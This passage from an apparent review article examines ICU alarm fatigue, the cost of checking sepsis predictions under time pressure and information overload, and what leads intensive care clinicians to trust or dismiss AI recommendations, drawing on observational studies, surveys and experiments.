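Hu and colleagues also repeat the common claim that 80 to 99% of ICU alarms are false. Much of this range depends on what authors count as false. The 99.4% figure in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, for example, combines false alarms with true ones that needed no action.

In San Francisco, four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms against the stored heart tracings and judged 88.8% of them false. They examined only six types of heart rhythm alarm, which made up about 3% of the alarms that sounded, so the figure does not describe ICU alarms in general. A single patient accounted for 45% of the sample, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too. The share of false alarms also varied by type, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, to 97% for ventricular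 bradycardia, a slow rhythm, so nurses have reason to treat the two differently.

A true alarm may still need no response. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that can be fatal if it persists, but guidelines do not call for drug treatment of episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped every episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Twelve of these were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, all of which were life-threatening.

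*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an older count by Lawless, in which staff in a paediatric ICU classified 2,176 alarms over seven days. They judged 68% false, had set off another 26% themselves while handling the patient, and changed treatment after 5%. The share of useless alarms is therefore 68% if only false alarms count, or 95% if all alarms that did not change treatment count. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and only 15.3% as false. The 80 to 99% range is reasonable for alarms that need no action but too high for alarms based on a wrong reading.

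Many alarms also end before anyone can respond. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*.

### Why false alerts weaken the response to true ones

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). Students worked on a demanding task while alarms of differing reliability interrupted them. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms proved true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

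Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when a person cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 80% of alarms are true, someone who answers them all is right 80% of the time, while someone who answers a random 80% is right only 68% of the time, because some of the ignored alarms are true and some of the answered ones are false.

Clinicians usually have more to go on than the students did, since they can see the patient. Signal-detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, describes how they might combine that evidence with an alert. It separates a person's ability to tell true alerts from false ones from the amount of evidence the person demands before acting. When the PPV is low, it makes sense to demand more evidence. The rule is to act on an alert if

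LR ≥ ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (cost of a needless check / cost of a missed case)

LR, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common the other evidence is in patients with the condition than in those without it.

Suppose a nurse receives 25 sepsis alerts over several weeks and one is true. The PPV is 4%, close to what researchers found at Tufts when they judged each prediction separately. A full check means blood tests and a call to the doctor. Suppose also that 80% of patients with sepsis have mottled skin or new confusion, and so do 20% of flagged patients without sepsis. Seeing at least one of these signs gives a likelihood ratio of 4, and seeing neither gives 0.25.

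With 24 false alerts for each true one, the first part of the formula equals 24. If missing a case is ten times as bad as doing a needless check, the nurse should act only when the likelihood ratio is at least 2.4, which here means on patients with one of the signs. She would do five or six full checks instead of 25, with an 80% chance of checking the septic patient. If she used probability matching and picked one of the 25 alerts at random, the chance would be 4%.

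How many patients the nurse should check depends heavily on how much worse a missed case is than a needless check. If a missed case is 100 times as bad, the required ratio falls to 0.24 and she should check all 25 patients. If the two are equally bad, the ratio is 24 and she should check none of them. Two nurses who agree about the model's accuracy could therefore respond very differently to it, and each needless check does more harm when a nurse has no time to spare.

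Nurses also have to learn the PPV from experience, and a few weeks' alerts may mislead them. At a PPV of 4%, a nurse who receives 25 alerts has a 36% chance of seeing no true ones. She could reasonably conclude that the system is useless, while a colleague who saw two true alerts would think much better of it.

### When no alert fires

A nurse may dismiss most sepsis alerts and still assume a patient is safe when no alert appears. That assumption can cause omission errors. At Michigan, sepsis developed in about 2% of the stays in which the Epic model sent no alert, compared with 4.1% of all stays, so patients without an alert still had about half the average risk.

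In a laboratory study, *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared automation that gave many false alarms with automation that missed many events. False alarms made people less willing to respond to an alarm and less willing to relax without one, while misses mainly affected their willingness to relax. A model that gives many false alarms might therefore lead nurses to check patients with no active alarm, which would take time but protect against omission errors. The participants were not clinicians, so the balance between these effects may be different in an ICU.

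### What observers have recorded

The closest direct test of the cry-wolf effect in hospital is a video study by Bonafide and colleagues (2015), *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. The team filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in a paediatric ICU and on a ward. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in the ICU and 99% on the ward needed no action. In both settings, the more alarms needing no action a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm that sounded while they were out of the room.

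The result fits alarm fatigue, but the researchers did not assign the alarms at random. A nurse who has heard many harmless alarms from a patient in two hours has good reason to think the next one is harmless. Busy periods also produce more alarms and leave less time to answer them.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied which alarms nurses answered in a Dutch neonatal ICU with private rooms. A camera photographed the doorway every five seconds while ten infants set off nearly 6,000 critical alarms, which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms, after a median of 55 seconds.

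The overall response rate was 26%, but it varied with the type and length of the alarm. The odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heart rate than for low oxygen, and rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded faster to unstable infants and more slowly to those with chronic illness. A typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, so many of the infants had recovered before anyone could have reached them. The study did not examine whether earlier false alarms changed the response to later ones.

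In an Iranian hospital, researchers observed 60 ICU nurses and classed 38.9% of their responses to alarms as effective before a training workshop, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. All these studies concern alarms from devices. A predictive alert, by contrast, warns of something that may happen hours later, so the nurse who responds often finds nothing wrong, even if the alert is right.

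Research on prescribing provides a larger body of evidence about alerts from record software. Clinicians who receive a drug warning can change the order or override the warning. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the early studies from hospital and outpatient settings in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found override rates of 49 to 96%.

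Override rates alone do not show whether clinicians were wrong to dismiss alerts. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), Adrian Wong, Amato and colleagues reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

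The best evidence on repetition comes from outside intensive care. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, analysed the responses of 112 primary care clinicians. Acceptance of reminders about recommended care fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against the idea that clinicians simply become numb to a familiar message.

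### Deaths linked to alarms

A patient's death at an American hospital in 2010 drew public attention to alarm fatigue. The patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. According to Drew and colleagues, federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

National totals are harder to interpret. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal, according to Sinno and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also report 566 deaths between 2005 and 2010 in a US Food and Drug Administration database, and attribute both sets of deaths to alarm fatigue.

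Attributing these deaths to alarm fatigue goes too far, because an alarm-related death need not involve anyone ignoring an alarm. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who died after staff turned off the alarms following surgery and did not turn them back on. A nurse manager interviewed by Liu and colleagues worried that a nurse might silence the monitor of a patient who had died, and that the next patient would be connected to it with the alarms still off. Fatigue may lead staff to switch alarms off, but so may a poorly designed monitor or a hurried handover. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals probably miss many deaths. They also cannot be used to estimate reliably how many deaths fatigue caused, and they do not separate intensive care from other settings.

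### What nurses report about themselves

Researchers have recently relied on questionnaires, partly because they are far cheaper than filming. The Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, developed in Berlin and published in 2023, has nine items and a maximum score of 36. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues gave it to nurses in five Munich ICUs in early 2024 for *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025). The 59 nurses who answered every item had a mean score of 17.7, which the team called moderate to high. Scores did not differ significantly by experience or working hours. However, only six of these nurses had a year's experience or less, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

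The score combines staff reactions to alarms with conditions on the ward. Five items ask about stress, lost concentration and interruptions. The other four ask whether the ward has up-to-date instructions, adjusts alarm limits, uses alarms that staff can tell apart and has colleagues who respond quickly. A calm and attentive nurse on a badly organised ward could score up to 16 points from those four items alone. Answers to the four items were also not very consistent with one another in Munich, with a reliability coefficient of 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.70. Hu and colleagues found better reliability (0.86) for the same items among 634 doctors and nurses in Chinese ICUs, but they did not measure how anyone responded to alarms either.

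Results vary widely between countries and questionnaires. Zeidabadinejad, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*, surveyed 219 ICU nurses in Iran with a different scale, and 57.5% scored as having no alarm fatigue. Higher scores were weakly correlated with poorer sleep (r = 0.23) and more burnout (r = 0.17), where r runs from −1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relationship.

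Likos and Tanrıkulu asked 175 nurses in Turkish neonatal and paediatric ICUs about missed care, meaning necessary care that staff delay or leave out. Nurses with more alarm fatigue gave more weight to shortages of staff and equipment and to poor communication as reasons for missed care. The correlations were weak, from 0.21 to 0.27, so alarm fatigue accounted for only 4 to 7% of the variation. Likos and Tanrıkulu write that alarm fatigue was associated with more missed care, but the correlations they report are with the reasons for missed care, not its amount. Their measure of the amount is also doubtful, because the items that nurses most often answered "never" were helping a child to walk and helping with the toilet, and 76% of the nurses worked with newborns, who do neither.

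A survey taken at one moment cannot show which problem came first. Alarms may disturb nurses' sleep, poor sleep may make alarms harder to bear, or night shifts may cause both. Nurses who are unhappy at work may also give more negative answers to every question. None of these four surveys compared a nurse's score with how many alarms she received or how quickly she answered them. In the review by Bråberg and colleagues, 93% of nurses in one study said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. That answer is closer to a measure of behaviour, but it still depends on nurses' memory and honesty. The review included studies regardless of their quality.

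### Fatigue or a sensible use of time

A nurse who responds less to frequent alerts may often have learned how unlikely they are to be true, although the term "alarm fatigue" implies that something has gone wrong with her. If 24 of every 25 alerts are false and another patient needs her now, leaving the alert until later can be the better decision, even when it turns out to be true.

One ICU nurse interviewed by Liu and colleagues described both a reasoned choice and something closer to desensitization. He would delay responding to a patient who set off alarms but stayed stable, and would go first to someone who needed immediate care. He also said that ventilator alarms often stopped before he arrived, "so gradually I might stop paying attention to it".

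On balance, the observational evidence suggests that clinicians respond selectively. Nurses in the Dutch unit went more often to long alarms and unstable infants, ICU clinicians were right about most of the drug alerts they dismissed, and primary care clinicians did not tire of new reminders. However, the Dutch nurses' odds of responding to a ventilator alarm were only about a third of their odds for a low-oxygen alarm. Ventilator alarms included those for disconnected circuits and breathing-tube problems, which can be serious, but the researchers did not establish how many of these alarms needed someone to come.

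Signal-detection theory suggests how to tell the two explanations apart. As false alarms accumulate, a nurse choosing sensibly should answer fewer of them but still answer most true alarms, whereas a desensitized nurse should answer fewer of both. Testing this would require filming nurses' responses, as Bonafide's team did, and having experts judge afterwards which alarms were true, as in the San Francisco study.

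An experiment could vary the number of alerts and their positive predictive value (PPV) separately. One group of nurses could receive five alerts a shift and another 25, with the same PPV and enough time to answer them all. If nurses respond only according to PPV, both groups should answer the same share of alerts. A lower share in the second group would suggest fatigue. Researchers could then raise the PPV and tell the nurses that they had done so. Nurses who respond according to PPV should soon answer more often, while desensitized nurses would continue to ignore alerts even though a larger share were now correct.

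## How information overload and time pressure affect the checking of a prediction

A nurse who takes an alert seriously still has to check whether it is right. When the sepsis score of the woman with pneumonia reaches 38, the nurse reopens the chart to see what has changed, examines her at the bedside, compares the findings with the score and decides whether to call the doctor. During this time, the nurse is not watching the man on noradrenaline.

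A full check can take several minutes. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study without time pressure, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) allowed ICU doctors about seven minutes per case to assess a patient, choose drug doses and reconsider them after seeing an AI recommendation. A nurse who already knows the patient would probably need less time.

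### When a check is worth the time

Checking makes sense if, on average, it prevents more harm than it causes by keeping the clinician from other work:

chance of a wrong action without the check × harm of that action > minutes needed × cost per minute

The chance of a wrong action without checking is 1 − PPV (the chance that the alert is false) if the clinician would follow the alert, and the PPV if the clinician would dismiss it. For each minute of checking, the rule counts the expected harm to other patients while the clinician is busy. It assumes that a check always reveals the right answer.

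Suppose that missing a case of sepsis does 100 units of harm, and that treating a patient who does not have sepsis does 10. Suppose also that leaving a stable second patient unattended while checking a prediction does an expected 0.2 units of harm a minute. If the second patient is unstable, with a 2% chance each minute of a collapse that does 100 units of harm because nobody responds in time, the expected harm is 2 units a minute. A seven-minute check then does 14 units of expected harm, compared with 1.4 if the second patient is stable.

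These values are invented, but the two PPVs below match the second Epic model's results at Tufts (per prediction) and in Oregon (per stay).

| | PPV of 4% | PPV of 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of dismissing the alert unchecked | 4 | 26 |
| Expected harm of following the alert unchecked | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Best choice if the second patient is stable (a check costs 1.4) | Check | Check |
| Best choice if the second patient is unstable (a check costs 14) | Dismiss | Follow |

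If the second patient is stable, the nurse should check both alerts. If the second patient is unstable, checking either alert is worse than taking the better shortcut, so she should dismiss the first alert and follow the second. With these numbers, following an alert becomes better than dismissing it at a PPV of about 9%.

A clinician who doesn't check a model's alerts has little basis for telling one from another, so she will tend to treat them all the same way. Time pressure can therefore lead her both to dismiss all of one model's alerts, which may look like alert fatigue, and to accept all of another's without question.

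If the nurse can find what she needs in two minutes, checking the alert with a PPV of 26% becomes worthwhile even when the second patient is unstable, because the check saves 7.4 units against a loss of 4. But a quick check may miss things. If it reveals only half of the false alerts, it saves 3.7 units, which is less than the loss. How easily staff can find the relevant facts may therefore matter as much as how busy they are.

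### How much there is to look through

Published counts of data points per ICU patient vary even more than counts of alarms. A 2025 paper, *User experience study to evaluate a clinical decision support system prototype*, cites a Canadian study that found a median of 1,348 data points per patient per day. *Standardized Comparison of Voice-Based Information and Documentation Systems to Established Systems* (2023), also citing earlier work, gives more than 1,000 per hour, which is at least 24,000 per day, or about 18 times the Canadian median.

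Much of the gap may depend on whether authors count all the data the devices produce or only the data the record keeps. According to *Exploring the clinical relevance of vital signs statistical calculations* (2023), record systems usually store one value per measurement every 15, 30 or 60 minutes, and more than 99% of the information generated at the bedside is lost. A monitor that measures heart rate every second produces 900 values in 15 minutes, of which the record keeps one. A nurse at the bedside may therefore see a brief fall in blood pressure that never reaches the predictive model.

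ICU staff use only a small part of the clinical information available to them. The 2023 review *Dealing with information overload* describes a study in three ICUs in which researchers observed and interviewed staff over a year and a half as they admitted new patients. Staff used an average of 11 out of 51 types of clinical information per patient. They used heart rate, oxygen saturation, breathing and blood pressure most often, each in more than half of the admissions.

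Even 11 items are a lot to hold in mind. Working memory typically holds five to nine, according to *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future*, a 2023 review, although experienced clinicians can group related values. The items are also hard to collect because ICU information is typically scattered across applications, devices and paper, as *Requirements for a Bespoke Intensive Care Unit Dashboard* (2022) describes. Showing everything on one screen might not help, because in a 2011 study by Ahmed and colleagues, cited in *Standardized Comparison*, people made more errors when they saw more ICU data.

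The time available for a check is also short. The dashboard study reports that a complex ICU patient receives 80 to 200 medical interventions a day, or one every 7 to 18 minutes. It also reports that, before the COVID-19 pandemic, one member of staff was typically responsible for up to ten patients a day. Both figures come from earlier work, and several people share the interventions. Still, at the upper rate, a patient would on average need another intervention about every seven minutes, which is as long as a full check takes.

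### Experiments with a time limit

No published experiment appears to have varied time pressure on ICU staff using a predictive model. The closest one with medical specialists comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. They judged 20 images without help and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds.

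The team measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). If a pathologist's own estimate was 40% and the AI's was 20%, the final answer would be about 30.4% at a reliance of 0.48 and about 29.2% at 0.54.

Part of this shift may not reflect reliance on the AI. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, their scale measures how far an answer moved but not in which direction. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one round to the next, which could raise the score of someone who ignored the AI. In a second analysis that accounted for direction, the AI's estimate also had more weight with the countdown (0.48) than without it (0.41), but the team did not formally test that difference.

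Harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 judgements (7%) in each condition. A switch counted as harmful when someone first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% cut-off and then followed the AI to the wrong side. After these switches, the final answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, that difference could easily be chance.

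Overall, the average error was lower with the AI, falling from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Staff using the AI under the countdown even did slightly better than staff working with neither. Practice may explain some of the gain, since everyone did the unaided round first.

An earlier paper from the same team, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), gives reliance scores of 0.49 and 0.55. These figures apparently come from the same experiment, so they should not count as a second confirmation. The paper also reports that participants' confidence hardly changed (3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it), so they seem to have been largely unaware of any loss of accuracy.

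A larger effect appeared among lay people solving puzzles. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants saw a timer that suggested a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant copied.

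| Help from the AI | Accuracy, untimed and timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed and timed | Over-reliance, untimed and timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 and 0.51 | 86 and 44 | Does not apply |
| Shown before the person answered | 0.77 and 0.74 | 76 and 41 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Shown after a first answer | 0.79 and 0.76 | 79 and 55 | 0.36 and 0.44 |

When people saw the recommendation first, the timer raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). Yet the AI improved their accuracy, compared with no help, by more with the timer (0.23) than without it (0.11), because people without the AI became much less accurate under time pressure. An AI that is usually right can improve hurried decisions on average while also causing more of the errors that remain.

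Swaroop and colleagues attribute the rise in over-reliance to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. Moving away from that information takes effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner. If so, time pressure should favour whichever opinion came first, including a person's own. An experiment by Cao and colleagues, described in the same paper, fits this explanation. Participants answered before they saw the AI's advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely less on the advice.

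*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in ambulance services, concludes that people follow AI less blindly when they have enough time after receiving its advice. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Cao's team. Rosbach's team also cites conflicting earlier studies, one in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced it.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found a pattern that anchoring does not fully explain. In their study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's answer and then kept or changed their own. The AI was right about half of the reviews. In the timed condition, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

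Among workers who also saw an AI-written explanation, those under time pressure were less likely to use right advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. A further statistical model clearly supported only the second effect. If they had simply kept to their first answers, they would have resisted wrong advice more. The result looks more like poorer judgement than greater trust in the AI. Workers under time pressure took about 20 seconds per review although they had 30, so they rushed more than the limit required.

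Together, these experiments make it plausible that a hurried clinician would follow a wrong alert more often, particularly if the alert arrives before the clinician has formed an opinion. A sepsis alert often reaches a nurse at that point, whereas a doctor who has just examined the patient may keep to an earlier judgement. The size of any such effect in intensive care is unknown. The pathologists had no patient to examine, and the other participants had no medical responsibility. Checking an alert on a real unit also takes time that could go to a second patient, and no participant had to make that choice.

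### Whether AI tools lighten the load

Many proposals for AI in intensive care aim to make such choices easier. In *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, Drudi, Matta and colleagues argue that software should take over gathering and summarizing data, watching for deterioration and forecasting how a patient will respond to treatment, so that doctors can concentrate on judgement. Under the rule above, a good summary would reduce the time a check takes, but the paper does not measure the design's effect on workload.

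A simulation suggests that an AI tool can also add work. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) asked 12 experienced children's diabetes specialists to manage a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Each specialist led a team that could consult a chatbot throughout. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, by then several generations old, and had access to the current treatment guidelines and a calculator. The chatbot only gave advice, although according to the paper's subtitle the simulation showed that AI is not ready to lead such care.

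The specialists rated the chatbot +1.4 for novelty but −1.2 for efficiency and −1.1 for dependability, on a scale from −3 to +3. In interviews afterwards, they said it added to their mental load because they had to supply exact, time-stamped data, pick out the useful parts of long answers and verify the results when they had least attention to spare. The chatbot could reproduce the guidelines correctly, but it could not distinguish a real potassium result from one caused by a damaged blood sample.

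The evidence for added load is weak because it comes from interviews with 12 people. Monzani and colleagues did not use a workload scale, and they describe no comparison group that managed the same case without the chatbot. Some of the burden is specific to chatbots, since a predictive model takes its data from the record and nobody has to type them in during an emergency. However, verifying the output would take time with either kind of tool.

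Better measurements support the opposite claim, though not for intensive care. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui et al., 2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare plots a patient's predicted risk over time, lists the factors behind the prediction and adds a short written summary. Each clinician worked on cases with and without it. With AICare, they reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018).

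Clinicians' accuracy and total time stayed about the same with AICare. Senior clinicians were slightly slower with the system because they used it to question the prediction and examine the data behind it. AICare therefore seems to have made checking feel easier without making it faster. When a unit is short of time, speed matters more than how hard the work feels. The extra confidence could also be a drawback, since the pathologists in Rosbach's experiment relied more on the AI in judgements they felt surer about.

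Evidence from nursing and intensive care does not settle whether AI reduces staff workload. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a 2025 analysis of ICU work, expects automated monitoring to free some of nurses' attention, but notes that doctors would still need expert knowledge to confirm or reject an AI's suggestions. *Beyond equipoise* (2026) calls the effect of self-adjusting ventilators on workload uncertain and argues that trials should measure nursing time as well as deaths. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of more autonomous systems, covered 13 reports, only two of which evaluated nurses working with live AI. They did not establish that the systems reduced nurses' total workload.

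### Which kinds of pressure researchers have tested

"Pressure" can mean several things, each of which affects the checking of a prediction differently. The third column of this table follows from the rule and from general knowledge of attention. The last column covers only the experiments described above.

| Condition | Meaning | Likely effect on a check | Tested with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
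| Time pressure | Fewer minutes than the task needs | Shortens or prevents it | Yes, with countdowns |
| Workload | How much needs attention at once | Raises the cost of each minute | Measured as a result, but not varied |
| Stress | The reaction of body and mind to a demand or threat | Narrows attention to a few facts | Only indirectly, with money at stake |
| Fatigue | Reduced capacity after long work or lost sleep | Makes it slower and less accurate | No |

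Information overload and time pressure usually occur together on a real unit. *Humanizing care in the ICU* (2026) describes focus groups at the Mayo Clinic in which 14 ICU staff spoke of time constraints, workload and information demands as shared pressures that shape how they give care. Focus groups cannot show which of the three makes someone skip a check. Experiments have a similar problem, because a countdown probably causes some stress as well as limiting time. Rosbach's team notes that time pressure in practice comes from the number of cases waiting, and that sleep, emotional state and relations with colleagues also affect stress at work.

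Haduong and Smith came closest to testing stress separately. In one condition without a time limit, workers lost 80 cents for every wrong answer. Yet their resistance to wrong advice fell by 6% on average when they saw no explanation and by 8% when they saw an AI-written one. However, a small fine is a poor substitute for the risk to a patient's life, and it resembles only brief stress. *From 911 to Hospital* distinguishes the short, intense stress of an emergency from the stress that builds up over a career, which an online session cannot reproduce.

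A short experiment also cannot show how staff behave after months with a model. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. Such changes can begin quickly. In another experiment by Swaroop's team, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. Over-reliance did not differ significantly between the two, apparently because people who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. If ICU staff do the same, a shortcut they adopt in a busy hour could last into a quiet one, when they would have time for a full check.

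## What makes intensive care staff trust or dismiss a prediction

Nurses and doctors have to decide whether to act on a prediction even if they haven't checked it. Researchers have mostly studied this decision through interviews and surveys of staff. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) instead watched ICU clinicians decide whether to follow the AI Clinician, the program that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis.

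### How 24 clinicians used the AI Clinician

The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, rebuilt the program using the records of 18,143 ICU patients. It then recruited 24 clinicians from a large American academic hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors on a unit, and three were fellows, doctors in specialist training. The other six were nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who make their own treatment decisions. The study did not include bedside nurses.

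Over a video call, each clinician worked through four patients from past records, thinking aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the fluid and the vasopressor. They had no AI for the first patient and saw a recommendation in plain text for the second. For the third, a chart also showed which measurements had most influenced how the AI classified the patient. For the fourth, a chart ranked five possible treatments.

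The researchers chose moments when the program disagreed with what most doctors had done. One patient was a 76-year-old woman with low blood pressure who was on a ventilator. The program recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid. Most attendings who saw her without the AI chose more fluid and no change in vasopressor.

The recordings showed four patterns of use:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with the AI | No visible influence | Followed in part | Followed completely |
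|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The seven who ignored the program chose a treatment based on their own assessment and kept to it. One attending rejected the program's advice to give a vasopressor and 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, because the patient's high blood sugar was probably making her lose a lot of fluid in her urine. Some of the seven still felt the program's influence. For example, another attending gave fluid as planned but said the advice had made them think more about using a vasopressor.

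The twelve negotiators judged the parts of a recommendation separately. One agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. Another did not object to the vasopressor but would have given fluid first and waited a couple of hours. A third, who already agreed with the general plan, was glad to use the program's figure for the amount of fluid.

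The three in the "consider" group followed the program completely when they were unsure and dismissed it when they were confident. The two in the "trust" group accepted at least part of every recommendation, often because they saw it as based on objective data.

The program had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions (63%), and clinicians followed it completely in 12 (17%). The 15 partly followed recommendations are the hardest to judge, because the program's estimated value for the recommended pair of doses does not apply to a clinician's own combination. A hospital that recorded only whether staff accepted or rejected each recommendation would miss these cases.

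Clinicians chose the program's recommended treatment about 42% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. Their agreement with the attendings' usual choice fell from 63% to 50% with the advice. Of the 36 decisions that differed from the usual choice, only six fully matched the program's recommendation. The advice may have moved some clinicians away from the usual treatment without leading them to choose the recommended one, although the differences in agreement were not statistically significant.

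Acceptance would probably be higher in ordinary use, since the researchers selected cases of disagreement. Each clinician made only three decisions with the AI, so someone in the "ignore" group may have seen three patients whose treatment seemed obvious.

### Past accuracy

ICU staff often want to see a model succeed before they rely on it. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) spent three days observing a cardiothoracic ICU, which treats patients after heart and chest surgery, and interviewing seven nurses, three advanced practice providers and four doctors. An experienced nurse wanted to see a model "be right a couple of times" first. A critical care doctor expected the team to trust a new model for a while based on its developers' figures, then judge it from experience after a couple of months.

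At a PPV of 26%, a nurse would need about eight alerts on average to see two correct ones. At 4%, she would need about 50, and might stop paying attention long before then.

Some staff also want more certainty than current sepsis models provide. They wanted alerts only when the model was at least 75% sure, or 85 to 90%, or, for the same critical care doctor, 99.999999%. Even the 75% standard would require about three quarters of alerts to be true, but the second Epic model's PPV never exceeded 50% at Mass General Brigham. Demands for near certainty may reflect tiredness with alarms more than a considered threshold, since all 14 people interviewed raised alarm fatigue. A much less certain alert can still justify a quick look at the patient.

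Staff can come to accept a model they were ambivalent about at first. Sivaraman and colleagues cite TREWS and *Sepsis Watch* as examples, and suggest that clinicians came to accept them partly because developers could test the models against known outcomes and doubtful staff could easily ignore them. Developers cannot test a treatment recommender against known outcomes in the same way.

### News that arrives in time

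Even an accurate prediction is of little use if staff already know what it predicts. The cardiothoracic unit had the same sepsis model in its record system as the rest of the hospital, but staff rarely used it. They told Barry's team that it did no better than their own judgement. Some thought it confused sepsis with cardiogenic shock, a condition common on such units in which a failing heart cannot pump enough blood. One advanced practice provider had worked in places where sepsis alerts came about four hours after the change in vital signs or laboratory results.

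*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, a study of the paediatric ICU at Mott Children's Hospital, found that automated sepsis alerts fired more than twice as often as desirable. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts, and many alerts came after bedside staff had already identified severe sepsis.

Yet staff also distrust predictions that contradict their own judgement. Participants in the cardiothoracic study said they lost trust both when they could have made a prediction themselves and when they disagreed with it. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs about a prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Twelve of the 14 linked trust to agreement with their own reasoning.

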